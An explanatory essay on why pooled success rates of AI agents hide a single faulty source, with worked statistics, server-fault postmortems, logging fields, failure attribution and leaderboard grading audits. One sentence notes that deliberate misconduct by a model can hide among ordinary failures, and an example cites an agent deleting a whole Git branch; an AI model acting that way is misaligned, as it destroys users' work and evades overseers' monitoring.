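# Detecting Per-Source Anomalies in Pooled Evaluation Results of AI Agents

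## Why a pooled success rate can hide one faulty source

An AI agent combines a language model with software that lets the model act, for example by searching a database, editing files, running code or sending messages. Organisations test agents by giving them tasks and counting how many they complete, and many monitor agents in daily use the same way. They usually combine the results into one percentage that covers many agents, vendors, or servers running the same model. That percentage can barely change when one contributor starts failing much more often, mostly because that contributor may account for only a small share of the results.

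A run is one attempt by an agent at one task. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls this a "trial". Model output varies, so the same agent can pass a task in one run and fail it in the next. A grader, which may be code, a second model or a person, decides whether the run passed by checking the result, for instance by looking in an airline's database to see whether a reservation exists. The scaffold is the software that gives the model tools, prompts and a loop in which to act, so evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and scaffold together. The log is the record of what the agent received, did and returned during the run. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) want it to also include the grader's decision and the rubric behind it.

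A source is anything that produced a group of runs and could have caused problems in them, such as an agent, a vendor, a model provider, a pool of servers, or a software version. One run usually has several sources.

If the grader gives each run a 1 for success and a 0 for failure, the success rate is the average score. *AI Agent Systems* (2026), an overview of how people build and test agents, defines it this way and calls a single headline figure insufficient. The pooled success rate is the average over the runs from all sources, and the pooled failure rate is 100% minus the pooled success rate. Disaggregation instead means calculating a separate result for each source. Barocas, Krones and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, use the term for results that evaluators report separately for different groups of people, and the same method works for groups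 of runs.

The baseline failure rate, which is the share of runs that fail for ordinary reasons with no source at fault, is often high for agents. *Evaluating More with Less* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues, 2026) gathered published results on ten agent benchmarks, with between 12 and 101 agents on each. On eight of the ten, the median agent failed more often than it succeeded. It failed 27.2% of the tasks on SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software issues), 60.0% on TAU-bench Airline (a simulated customer-service desk) and 76.7% on CORE-Bench Hard (reproducing research results).

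These figures are only a rough guide to baselines. They include older models and failures that no agent could have avoided. Kirgis and colleagues reviewed the 50 airline tasks and found errors or ambiguities in 25 of them. But every agent given a broken task fails it, so these failures still belong in the baseline for comparing agents.

### How far one source can move the pool

Suppose one source contributes a share w of all runs. Its failure rate rises by d, from p to p + d, while every other source stays at p. The pooled failure rate is the average of the sources' rates, weighted by their shares:

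(1 − w) × p + w × (p + d) = p + w × d

If a source supplies a fraction w of the runs and its failure rate changes by d, the pooled failure rate changes by w × d. This holds even if the other sources have different rates, because their contributions to the pooled rate stay the same. For example, if a source with a twentieth of the runs normally fails 60% of them and starts failing all of them, its failure rate rises by 40 points, but the pooled failure rate rises by only 2.

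Would anyone notice? That depends on how much the pooled rate wanders anyway. The usual measure is the standard error, the typical distance between a rate observed in a sample and the true rate behind it. For pass/fail results, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives it as

√( p × (1 − p) / n )

where n is the number of runs. The term p × (1 − p) comes from a single run. Write 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, so that the average is p. With probability p the run lands at a distance of 1 − p from that average, and with probability 1 − p it lands at a distance of p. The mean squared distance is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). Averaging n independent runs divides this by n, and the square root brings it back to the scale of a rate.

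The expression is zero when p is 0 or 1 and largest when p is one half. A fair coin is as unpredictable as a two-way outcome can be, while something that happens 98% of the time is easy to predict. The curve is quite flat in the middle, and agent benchmarks mostly have failure rates in that range, where the standard error is close to its maximum. At every one of the ten median failure rates that Asgari and colleagues list, the standard error for a given number of runs is at least 84% of its maximum, compared with 28% at a failure rate of 2%.

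### Twenty agents, one of them faulty

In an invented example, a tester evaluates 20 agents. For each agent, the tester draws 200 tasks at random from one large stock, and the agent attempts each task once, making 4,000 runs in all. The baseline failure rate is 60%, but one agent has a fault and fails 75% of the time.

The tester would expect 2,400 failures in 4,000 runs without the fault and 2,430 with it. The fault therefore raises the expected pooled failure rate by 0.75 points, from 60% to 60.75%. The standard error of a rate near 60% over 4,000 runs is 0.77 points, so the increase is about one standard error, and batches of runs often differ by that much by chance.

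*Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) describes the dominant monitoring approach as tracking averages and alerting when one crosses a threshold. If the threshold for the pooled figure were 1.96 standard errors above the baseline, a common choice, the alarm would go off in about one in six samples that contain the faulty agent and one in forty that do not. It would therefore miss the fault about five times out of six.

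Taken alone, the faulty agent should have failed about 120 of its 200 runs, but it failed about 150. The standard error is larger with only 200 runs, at 3.46 points, but the other agents no longer dilute the 15-point rise, so the agent is 4.3 standard errors from the baseline. A healthy agent would do that badly on the order of once in 100,000 samples. This calculation treats the 60% baseline failure rate as known; estimating it from the other 19 agents lowers the result only to 4.2. A tester who checks all 20 agents has 20 chances of a false alarm and so needs a stricter threshold, but 4.3 is still well above it.

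The outcome changes if the agents rarely fail, for example if the baseline failure rate is 2% and the faulty agent's rate rises by the same 15 points, to 17%, with everything else unchanged.

| | Baseline 60% | Baseline 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate of the faulty agent | 75% | 17% |
| Expected failures in the pool without the fault | 2,400 | 80 |
| Expected failures in the pool with the fault | 2,430 | 110 |
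| Shift in the pooled failure rate | 0.75 points | 0.75 points |
| Standard error of the pooled rate | 0.77 points | 0.22 points |
| Shift of the pool, in standard errors | 1.0 | 3.4 |
| Distance of the faulty agent from the baseline, in standard errors | 4.3 | 15 |

The pooled success rate still shifts by 0.75 points, because w × d has not changed. But thirty extra failures are much easier to detect on top of 80 than on top of 2,400, so the same alarm would now go off about nine times in ten.

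This is probably why people trust pooled monitoring of agents more than they should. Conventional software tests nearly always pass, so a drop in the total means that something broke. Anthropic recommends keeping a similar suite for agents, called regression evals, which should pass almost 100% of the time, so that a decline signals a fault. Capability evals use harder tasks, most of which agents fail at first. Someone who watches the total on capability evals as they would on regression evals has moved from the right-hand column of the table to the left.

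In both columns, the pool's signal is about 22% of the faulty source's. Measured in standard errors, the faulty source's signal is d × √(wN) / √(p(1 − p)), where N is the total number of runs, and the pool's is w × d × √N / √(p(1 − p)). The ratio of the second to the first is √w. With 20 equal sources, pooling therefore weakens the signal by a factor of √20, or about 4.5, regardless of the baseline or the number of runs.

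Collecting more data in the same proportions helps, but the tester would need 20 times as many runs, 80,000 in all, to make the fault as clear in the pool as it already is in the faulty agent's own 200 runs. Adding more healthy agents makes the fault harder to detect. With 100 agents at 200 runs each, the same fault shifts the pooled success rate by 0.43 standard errors.

### When the runs are not independent

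All the standard errors above assume independent runs. The runs in the example were independent because the tester used each task once per agent, but real evaluations often repeat tasks. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), an agent attempted 150 tasks eight times each. It succeeded all eight times on 77 tasks and never on 28. For those 105 tasks, runs two to eight added almost nothing to what the first run showed about the agent's overall success rate. If 200 runs consist of eight attempts at each of 25 tasks, they give far less information about that rate than one attempt at each of 200 tasks.

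Miller deals with this through clustered standard errors, which account for correlations between related results. On three sets of related questions, the clustered standard errors were 1.10, 1.88 and 3.05 times the naive ones. A factor of three would reduce the faulty agent's deviation from 4.3 standard errors to 1.4, which would be weak evidence of a fault. For this purpose, the Python library *evalci* (2026) computes intervals and significance tests from the table of per-item results that an evaluation already produces.

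A pooled rate can still hide a faulty source when results are not independent. The shift of w × d depends only on proportions, and repeated tasks widen the pooled standard error along with the others.

### Shifts that cancel, and zeros that look alike

A pooled rate hides a faulty source most completely when another source moves in the opposite direction. If a second agent in the example drops from 60% to 45% failures while the faulty one rises to 75%, the expected pooled rate is exactly 60%, and no number of runs will reveal either change in the pooled rate. The second agent may really have improved, or its grader may have started to accept wrong answers. Changing a grader can shift results both ways. Liu (2026) applied revised grading criteria to 800 stored airline runs in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, and 77 outcomes flipped, some from failure to success and some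 from success to failure. Pooled rates can also mislead when sources run different proportions of easy and hard tasks, which can even reverse the ranking of two sources.

Splitting results by source will not reveal a fault that all sources share, because the fault becomes part of the baseline. Boston and colleagues tested a document-auditing system with a defect that made it read every document as an invoice. They ran it on synthetic files for 100 companies, each in a clean version and a version with a planted error, and their monitors fired in the same pattern on the clean files and on the planted errors. This shows that such masking can happen but gives little evidence of how often, because the study used one deliberately immature system and invented data, and four of the five authors work at one company, Reins AI. Boston and colleagues expect only partial masking from a defect that affects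 some inputs and not others.

A pass/fail record also stores every kind of failure as the same number, zero. Kirgis and colleagues give the example of two coding agents, one that fails because of a small syntax error and one that fails by deleting an entire Git branch (a whole line of development in a software project). Both score zero, as does an agent that declines to attempt the task.

Some zeros come from runs that were never graded. In *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (2026), which tests how agents recover from a failed start, most episodes never reached the program that checks the result because the model had not followed the required protocol, and these episodes were recorded as zero reward. Liu found ungraded runs stored as failures on a public leaderboard. *Zero2Repo* (2026), a benchmark in which agents write whole software projects, counts a run as a success only if every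 test passes, so a submission that passes 99% of the tests gets the same score as no submission.

Zeros for wrong answers are easy to separate from zeros for failed runs if the logs exist. *TeamGym* (2026), a test of decision-making by teams of agents, divides unsuccessful runs into valid but wrong decisions and interface failures, in which the answer did not arrive in the required format. A single agent had 4 interface failures in 1,304 runs, while teams whose members all had the full context had 153. The teams succeeded in 31.0% of runs, compared with 75.3% for the single agent, but a reader could not tell from those percentages alone that part of the drop came from unusable answers.

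Breaking success rates down by source does not show whether the kind of failure has changed. An agent can fail 60% of its runs, the same rate as before, while 12 of its 120 failures are now deleted records instead of wrong answers. Detecting that change requires examining the failures as well as counting them. Deliberate misconduct by a model can also go unnoticed among ordinary failures.

### When the pooled rate is the right figure

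The pooled rate can hide a faulty agent, but it is the right figure for estimating a total. An operator who spreads 100,000 jobs evenly over the 20 agents and wants to know how many will fail should include the faulty agent in the rate, which gives about 60,750 failures. A random sample of the jobs gives an unbiased estimate, as Asgari and colleagues note, but sampling that favours likely failures can make it very inaccurate. When they picked a fifth of the SWE-bench Verified tasks by how hard a judge model rated them on several factors, the estimated success rate was typically off by 25.8 points, compared with 3.3 for a random fifth.

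The operator also has to decide what the pooled rate should estimate. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by NIST, the US standards institute, separates two quantities. ExecutiveGov, a news site on US government, summarises them as accuracy on a fixed set of questions and accuracy over a wider population of similar questions. A pooled rate can estimate either, but the second estimate carries extra uncertainty from the choice of questions.

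The pooled rate also holds only while the mix of sources stays fixed. If the faulty agent is the cheapest and the operator starts sending it 40% of the jobs, with the rest going to the healthy agents, the failure rate becomes 60% + 0.4 × 15 points, or 66%. The old pooled figure of 60.75% is then more than five points too low, and the operator needs each agent's rate to calculate the new one.

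## Deciding what counts as a source and recording it with every run

Splitting results by source exposes a fault only if the split matches the fault's cause. Suppose that all 20 agents in the example are healthy, but one of the ten server pools they run on is faulty. Runs on that pool fail 75% of the time instead of 60%, and the pool handles a tenth of every agent's runs. Each agent then fails 61.5% of the time, only 0.4 standard errors above the baseline, and comparing the agents with one another doesn't reveal the fault because all 20 failure rates have risen equally. The failure rate across all runs is a stronger signal, at 1.9 standard errors above the baseline. Splitting by server pool groups the 400 affected runs together, and their failure rate is 6.1 standard errors above the baseline.

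The tester can split the results by server pool only if the pool is recorded for each run. People tend to record the agent and the model because they set out to compare those, and to overlook the server pool as a source until one breaks.

### Three overlapping server faults

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that made some of its Claude models' answers worse in August and September 2025. Anthropic serves these models on several kinds of chip, both directly and through two cloud platforms, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Vertex AI.

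One was a routing error. Anthropic had set up servers for an upcoming version of its Sonnet 4 model that could process up to a million tokens (word fragments) at once. From 5 August, 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests went to those servers by mistake. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, misrouted more requests, and the share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August.

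The other two faults affected servers that used TPUs, Google's AI chips. In one, a misconfiguration occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that did not belong, so an English question might get Thai characters in the middle of the answer. In the other, new code for choosing the next token triggered a compiler bug that could drop the most probable token. Whether the bug appeared depended on the batch size (how many requests a chip processes together) and on whether debugging tools were switched on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

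| Fault | Models | Platforms | Fix | Fields that separate the affected requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | All three, at very different rates | 4 to 18 September | Server pool, platform |
| Stray characters | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Anthropic's own only | 2 September | Chip type, software version |
| Dropped token | Haiku 3.5; possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | Anthropic's own only | 4 to 12 September | Chip type, software version, batch size |

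Recording only the model name would not have been enough. Sonnet 4 had two of these faults at once, and perhaps all three, so even a clear drop in its results would not have shown which fault caused it.

Anthropic does not report how much worse the misrouted answers were. If they failed 15 points more often on tasks with a 60% baseline, misrouting 0.8% of requests would raise the pooled failure rate by 0.12 points. A rise that small would reach two standard errors only after about 667,000 requests. If the server pool were recorded with each request, the 15-point difference would reach two standard errors after 43 misrouted requests, about the number expected in 5,300 requests overall.

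Anthropic's usual checks were benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance metrics, spot checks and trial deployments to small groups. The company gives several reasons why these missed the faults. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a test could pass despite a bad step. The evaluations were noisy, and the company relied on them too heavily. Symptoms and rates differed between platforms, which made the complaints look like random variation. When complaints jumped on 29 August, engineers did not immediately connect them with that day's load-balancing change, because they had no clear way to match reports to recent changes. If each complaint had been tagged with its server pool, they could have found the connection by counting complaints per pool.

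### Counting requests and counting users

The misrouted share never exceeded 16% of requests in any hour, yet about 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during the period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Both figures can be right because people send many messages. If each request independently has a chance q of going astray, a user who sends m requests has a chance of

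1 − (1 − q)^m

of being hit at least once. At 0.8%, that chance reaches 30% after 45 requests. At 16%, it takes three.

The requests were not independent, though, because routing was "sticky". Once a request had gone to a wrong server, the follow-ups were likely to go there too. Suppose 1,000 users send 50 requests each, and 0.8% of the requests, or 400, are misrouted. If these fall at random, they reach about 330 users, most of whom get just one. If routing is perfectly sticky, 8 users have all their requests misrouted and the other 992 have none. The rate per request is the same in both cases. Sticky routing is presumably why some users complained bitterly while others saw normal performance.

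An agent's run resembles a user in that one run may make dozens of calls to a model. Scattered bad calls might barely change the success rate if the agent recovers from each, but a run made up entirely of bad calls may have no chance of succeeding. The server pool belongs in the record of each call because one run can use several pools. The rate per call is better for finding a faulty server, and the rate per run or per user is better for judging the harm.

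### What the first set of remedies would have caught

Anthropic added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process. The test should catch the Thai text but not the misrouting, and probably not the dropped token, which can make an answer worse without adding odd characters. The company also developed evaluations that better distinguish working implementations from broken ones. These could catch either TPU fault if they run on the affected chips and, for the compiler bug, at the affected batch sizes. They can't catch a routing fault if every test request goes to the right server.

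Running evaluations continuously on production systems comes closest to covering the misrouting. But if 0.8% of requests are misrouted, a set of 200 independent test requests would contain 1.6 misrouted requests on average, and one set in five would contain none. If all 200 were sent in a single session, sticky routing would probably send most of them to the same kind of server, usually the right one. The tests would therefore need many separate sessions and a record of where each request went.

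Anthropic also promised better tools for investigating user feedback. These tools shorten an investigation once it begins, but they would have helped less in early August, when the company could not tell the first complaints from ordinary variation.

### Three product changes that looked like one decline

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, describes a similar mix of overlapping problems in the software around the model. These problems did not affect the API, through which other programs call Claude.

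On 4 March Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which governs how long the model thinks, from high to medium, and restored it to high on 7 April. On 26 March it released a change meant to clear old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for over an hour. A bug cleared the reasoning again on every later turn, so Claude kept working with less and less memory of why it had made its earlier choices. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April. On 16 April it added an instruction to keep answers short, then removed it on 20 April because, combined with other prompt changes, it had hurt coding quality.

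Each change affected a "different slice of traffic on a different schedule", and the total looked like broad, inconsistent degradation. A chart of the total would have been hard to read because two of the changes overlapped from 26 March to 7 April, none was in force between the fix of 10 April and the new prompt of 16 April, and then quality fell again for another reason. Anyone who had recorded only the model would have seen "Opus 4.6" throughout. Separating the causes required knowing the effort setting, the software build, the prompt version and how long the session had been idle.

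The remedies again fit some faults better than others. Anthropic will run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives. This would probably have caught the April instruction, since a broader set of evaluations later showed a 3% drop on Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. It would not have helped with the idle-session bug, which was not a prompt change.

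More staff will also use the exact public version of Claude Code. This would have avoided an internal experiment that made the bug harder to reproduce. But an unrelated change in how the product displayed reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested external builds. Automated code review looks more promising for this bug. In a retrospective test, Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had all the relevant code, while Opus 4.6 did not. However, the test covered only one known bug, and Opus 4.7 was released three weeks after that bug shipped.

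The lower effort setting was a different problem, because internal evaluations had already shown slightly lower intelligence at medium effort and Anthropic accepted that in exchange for faster answers. More evaluations of the same kind would only have confirmed this result. The gradual rollouts Anthropic now plans for such trade-offs might have revealed users' objections sooner.

### Fields to store with each run

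The two postmortems suggest a minimum record. Where a value can change during a run, it belongs with each model call.

| Field | What to store | What it can separate |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact identifier, including any dated release | Faults limited to Opus 4.1 or Haiku 3.5 |
| Scaffold and prompt version | Build number, full prompt or a fingerprint of it, effort setting, active experiments | All three changes of spring 2026 |
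| Provider | The company and platform that answered the call | Misrouting that peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Vertex AI |
| Server pool or hardware | The servers and chips that handled the call | The three faults of 2025 |
| Session | An identifier, the position of the call, the idle time before it | Sticky routing and the idle-session bug |
| Evaluator version | The grader's code, model and rubric | Scores that move because the grader changed |
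| Task source | The dataset and its version, or the customer queue, with a task identifier | Differences that come from the tasks |
| Time | The start and end of each call | Effects of a change with a known date |

The server field has to show where a call went, which may differ from where the configuration would have sent it. During the misrouting, a log of intended destinations would have shown nothing wrong. Customers of a model provider often can't see the server pool, but they can store the time, the platform and any request identifier returned, so that the provider can look up the rest. Public status pages are a poor substitute because they can combine too much. OpenAI's incident notice *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) warns that the company reports availability across all tiers, models and error types together.

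OpenAI has used similar fields to investigate complaints about Codex, its coding agent. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the headline product metrics had shown no problem. The Codex team linked user feedback to the hardware behind each conversation. It also trained predictors of whether users kept coming back, using the model, software build, operating system, time of day, server cluster, hardware and subscription plan as inputs. These gave weak evidence of a problem with some older hardware. Evaluations on each hardware type also found slight performance problems on the older hardware, and OpenAI removed it. The evaluations are stronger evidence than the predictions, because people may stop using a product for reasons unrelated to its quality. The team found no single large fault, but it did find smaller ones, including one that made the model switch languages mid-sentence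 in fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

### How finely to split the results

Storing another field costs little, but splitting by it leaves fewer runs in each group. Suppose that a fault adds d to the failure rate in a share w of all N runs, and that one slice, with a share s of the runs, contains all of the affected ones. The slice's failure rate rises by d × w/s, and its standard error is √(p(1 − p)/(sN)). Dividing the first by the second gives the signal in standard errors:

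w × d × √N / √(s × p(1 − p))

Narrowing the slice strengthens the signal until s equals w, when the slice contains only the affected runs. Narrowing it further removes affected runs without raising the failure rate, so the signal weakens.

In the example with the faulty server pool, splitting the runs by pool gives a signal of 6.1 standard errors. Splitting by both pool and agent leaves only 20 runs in each cell, and the signal drops to 1.4. The tester must also check 200 cells instead of ten, so more of them will look bad by chance. Each added field multiplies the number of cells. Seven fields with four values each make 16,384 combinations, about four times the number of runs.

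It is sensible to record everything and split the results by one field at a time, starting with whatever someone can change separately, such as a prompt, a software build or a server pool. Splitting by two fields needs a reason, such as the compiler bug that appeared only for certain combinations of batch size and model configuration. Each slice also needs a minimum number of runs. The Codex team faced the same constraint with complaints, since Tibo wanted enough feedback to flag anomalies in any cluster or hardware configuration.

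### When several agents produce one result

Recording sources is more complicated for a team of agents because the grader usually scores only the final answer. If a planner, a searcher and a coder take part in every run, all three have the same failure rate, so splitting the results by agent can't show which one caused the failures.

With a fixed team of agents, someone has to trace each failed run back to the member that caused it, which researchers call failure attribution. The operator can avoid this by randomly assigning one of two versions of the searcher to each run and comparing the two groups' failure rates.

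*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin et al., 2025) assigns a failure to the agent that made the earliest decisive mistake. A mistake is decisive if the run would have succeeded with a correct action in its place, keeping the earlier steps the same and letting the later ones adapt. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang et al., 2026) uses a different rule. If one agent invents a fact and a later fact-checking agent lets it through, it assigns the failure to the checker, because the run could still have been saved until then. The same failures could therefore count against the agent that invented the fact under one rule and the checker under the other, so a team has to choose its rule before comparing its agents.

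Zhang and colleagues tested how well language models can attribute failures, using 184 annotated failures from 127 systems. GPT-4o, their main judge, named the right agent in 53.5% of cases with their best method for agents, and the right step in 14.2% with a different method that worked better for steps. Newer models do much better on the same benchmark. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 named the right agent in 67% of the shorter logs and the right step in 51%. For the longer logs, the figures were 82% and 36%. These longer-log figures are rough, because the percentages are all multiples of 1/28, which suggests a test set of only 28 logs.

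Models trained for the task can do better. *ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) reports 81% for agents and 63% for steps, against at most 68% and 33% for the prompting methods tested. But *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) questions the labels in TracerTraj, one of the datasets used in *ASCon*, because an automated process produced them.

Human labelers also disagree about which steps contribute to a failure. In and colleagues asked three experts to mark every such step in 289 logs of failed runs. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, 16.2% were marked by all three and 56.1% by only one. They conclude that many failures have several defensible explanations, and that scores on earlier benchmarks are low partly because those benchmarks require a single answer. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) likewise warns that a complete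 log may support several causal explanations, and that the last visible error is often just where the problem surfaced.

For finding a bad agent, the total over many runs matters more than any single verdict. On the hand-built system that Zhang and colleagues examined, all three of their methods agreed with the human annotators on which agent was most often responsible, despite many individual errors. Errors can still make a change in an agent's share of the failures look smaller than it is. Suppose a team has four agents and one agent's true share rises from 25% to 40%. If the judge is right 55% of the time and spreads its mistakes evenly over the three agents not at fault, the measured share rises only from 25% to 31%. At 80% accuracy it reaches 36%. Mistakes that always land on the same agent are worse, since they can make a healthy agent look faulty.

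### What privacy rules leave open to inspection

Anthropic restricts when its engineers may read users' conversations, particularly those that users have not submitted as feedback. The company says this kept engineers from examining the interactions they needed to reproduce the 2025 faults. The provenance fields partly help, because most contain no conversation text. An engineer can count complaints per server pool without opening any of them. Very narrow slices still need care, because one customer's runs on one pool in one hour may identify that customer.

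Attribution within teams suffers more because it depends on the text. Chen and colleagues found that when the judge could see the agents' outputs but not their inputs, its accuracy fell from 66% to 56% in identifying the responsible agent and from 30% to 19% in identifying the responsible step. They also estimate that outputs alone are not enough for reliable attribution in at least 21% of the failures that Zhang and colleagues collected. Conversations that users choose to submit can supply some of the missing text, and OpenAI's Codex team traced such reports to the exact hardware involved. But people who report problems are not a random sample of users, so their conversations can help explain a fault but don't show how common it is.

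## Making the figures of different sources comparable

A tester who has recorded the source of every run can calculate a failure rate for each source. Before comparing those rates, the tester needs to check that the grader treated every source alike and that the sources faced similar tasks. The grading check comes first because correcting for harder tasks is pointless if the recorded failures are wrong.

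### Runs that never reached the grader

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), based at Princeton University, publishes results for many combinations of model and scaffold. The paper that introduced it, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, reports 21,730 runs and describes a shared test harness meant to eliminate common implementation bugs. In November 2026, Liu published an audit of HAL and of the leaderboard for tau2-bench, a customer-service benchmark, using only files the two projects had released.

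HAL ran nine models on the airline tasks of TAU-bench under two scaffolds. Tool-Calling is specific to that benchmark, while the Generalist is HAL's general-purpose agent. On the 41 tasks (of 50) whose correct solution reads or changes the database, the Generalist scored 13 points lower than Tool-Calling overall, and lower with eight of the nine models. A reader could easily conclude that general-purpose agents do badly at specialised work.

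The gap came from how conversations ended. TAU-bench grades a run only when it formally ends, which happens when the agent calls a terminating tool, such as a transfer to a human, or when the simulated customer replies with a stop signal. The Generalist often sent a closing message and quit. The simulated customer usually didn't reply with the stop signal, so the grader never checked the database and HAL stored the run as a failure. TAU-bench graded 98% of Tool-Calling's runs and 51% of the Generalist's.

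Liu graded the missing runs offline by replaying the agent's actions and applying the benchmark's rule. The Generalist's success rate rose from 0.30 to 0.43 while Tool-Calling's barely changed, leaving the two tied instead of 13 points apart.

Most of that gain came from tasks that only require reading the database. TAU-bench passes such a task whenever the database ends up unchanged, so an agent can pass without helping the customer. But Tool-Calling already benefited from the same leniency. On tasks that require a change to the database, the Generalist's score still rose from 0.28 to 0.33, and all 23 newly passing runs contained the required change. The results for individual models are less certain, because each is based on only 40 to 82 Generalist runs.

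The graded fraction is the share of a source's runs that the grader actually scored. If it is g, and the source succeeds in a share s of its graded runs, a system that stores ungraded runs as failures will record a success rate of

g × s

In the example with 20 agents, a healthy agent succeeds 40% of the time. If the grader skips 75 of that agent's 200 runs at random, g is 62.5% and the recorded success rate is 25%, so the agent would look the same as the faulty one, which fails 75% of the time.

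Leaving out the ungraded runs doesn't solve the problem, because they may differ from the graded ones. If 51% of the runs on the 41 tasks were also graded, the Generalist succeeded in about 59% of its graded runs and, based on Liu's figures, in about 27% of its ungraded ones. A tester who can't regrade the runs can still give limits for the overall success rate. It is 30% if every ungraded run counts as a failure and 79% if every one counts as a success, which is far too wide a range for ranking two scaffolds.

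### Errors in costs, logs and regrading

HAL also lists what each run cost. Its logging software often records a model call twice, once for a wrapper and once for the call inside it, and the harness added up both. The reported usage was exactly double the true figure in 70 of 134 runs and correct in 46. One run with Claude Opus 4.1 was listed at $149.98 when it had cost $74.99. The doubling depended on the scaffold and the model's provider, so it could change which agent looked cheapest, which doubling every cost would not do. Two agents that cost the same could appear to differ by a factor of two.

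Another error added actions to the logs that the agent never took. TAU-bench's grader works out the correct final state by replaying the reference solution in the environment the agent used, and the environment adds those steps to the agent's list of actions. Liu found the grader's steps in 68% of 2,334 airline records. In 58 records, the agent had called no tools, but the record still showed the complete correct solution. Someone reading these logs to find out why a source fails would be reading the grader's steps along with the agent's.

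Regrading old runs with a newer grader also causes problems, even when the new grader is better. A correct and announced fix to tau2-bench's banking tasks moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth. The revised airline criteria flipped 77 of 800 outcomes, changed individual models' scores by −7 to +2.5 points, and swapped the order of two models. On the telecom tasks, the regrading command identified a certain type of run by the agent's exact name. Four files used a similar name, so the command rebuilt the environment without the customer's tools, and their scores fell by 59 to 82 points. The command printed warnings about individual calls but still reported a score.

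Liu proposes some cheap checks:

- Report the graded fraction beside every success rate, and count ungraded runs separately.
- Add up costs over the outermost logged calls only, and print the ratio of the full sum to this one. A ratio of exactly two points to double counting.
- Label each logged action with whoever produced it: the agent, the simulated user or the grader.
- Store the grader's version with each score, publish the outcomes that change in a regrade, and stop the regrade if too many replayed tool results fail to match.
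- Put a list of known errors inside the archive, where people who download it will find it.

The graded fraction is probably the most useful of these figures for finding a faulty source. It takes one count per source, and a source with an unusually low graded fraction needs its grading checked before its agent.

HAL's maintainers reproduced all three HAL errors and put notes on the leaderboard within five weeks of Liu's 3 September report. The notes describe the Generalist's airline results as a lower bound that readers can't compare directly with Tool-Calling's. As of 3 November, HAL's maintainers had not corrected its archives or recalculated its costs, and tau2-bench's maintainers had neither replied nor merged a volunteer's fix for the telecom problem.

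Two leaderboards are too few to show how common such errors are. Audits can also contain errors. The first version of Liu's audit used too simple a rule for recognising graded runs and missed 73 of the Generalist's.

### A worse vendor with a better total

Now suppose that the grader scored every run correctly, and that two vendors handled 200 tasks each.

| | Vendor X | Vendor Y |
|---|---|---|
| Hard tasks | 120 failures in 160 runs (75%) | 34 failures in 40 runs (85%) |
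| Easy tasks | 8 failures in 40 runs (20%) | 48 failures in 160 runs (30%) |
| All tasks | 128 failures in 200 runs (64%) | 82 failures in 200 runs (41%) |

Y has a much lower overall failure rate than X, but it fails 10 percentage points more often on both hard and easy tasks. X's overall rate is higher because 80% of its tasks were hard, compared with 20% of Y's. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

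If X had received Y's tasks and kept its own failure rates, it would have failed 30 hard tasks and 32 easy ones, or 31% of the total. X's harder tasks therefore raise its overall failure rate by 33 points (64 minus 31), and its better performance lowers it by 10, which leaves the 23-point gap in the table.

The 33 points are the product of two differences. The vendors' shares of hard tasks differ by 60 points, and X's failure rates on the two kinds of task differ by 55 points (0.60 × 55 = 33). If either difference is small, task mix has little effect on the comparison, however large the other is.

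### Observed and expected failures

A tester with many sources needs one number for each that takes its tasks into account. The usual choice is the ratio of observed to expected failures. If a source attempted n₁ tasks of one kind, n₂ of another and so on, and the reference failure rates for those kinds are r₁, r₂ and so on, the expected number of failures is

E = n₁r₁ + n₂r₂ + …

With reference failure rates of 75% for hard tasks and 20% for easy ones, X is expected to fail 160 × 0.75 + 40 × 0.20 = 128 tasks. It failed 128, so its ratio is 1.00. Y is expected to fail 40 × 0.75 + 160 × 0.20 = 62 tasks but failed 82, a ratio of about 1.32. If the reference rates are known exactly, Y's 20 extra failures amount to 3.5 standard errors.

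The reference rates should come from data other than the suspect source's, such as results from the other sources or from an earlier period that the tester trusts. Estimating them from X and Y pooled would give 77% for hard tasks and 28% for easy ones. Y's expected failures would then rise to about 76 and its ratio would fall to 1.08, because the reference rates would include Y's own failures. This matters less with 20 sources of similar size, but a vendor that handles most of the easy tasks can still largely determine the reference rate for them.

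The ratio compares a source with the reference, but two sources' ratios aren't strictly comparable. If Y had received X's tasks, it would have failed 148 where the reference predicts 128. Its ratio would have been 1.16 instead of 1.32, although it worked equally well. To compare the vendors directly, the tester can apply each one's failure rates to the same mix of tasks. With equal numbers of hard and easy tasks, X would fail 47.5% and Y would fail 57.5%.

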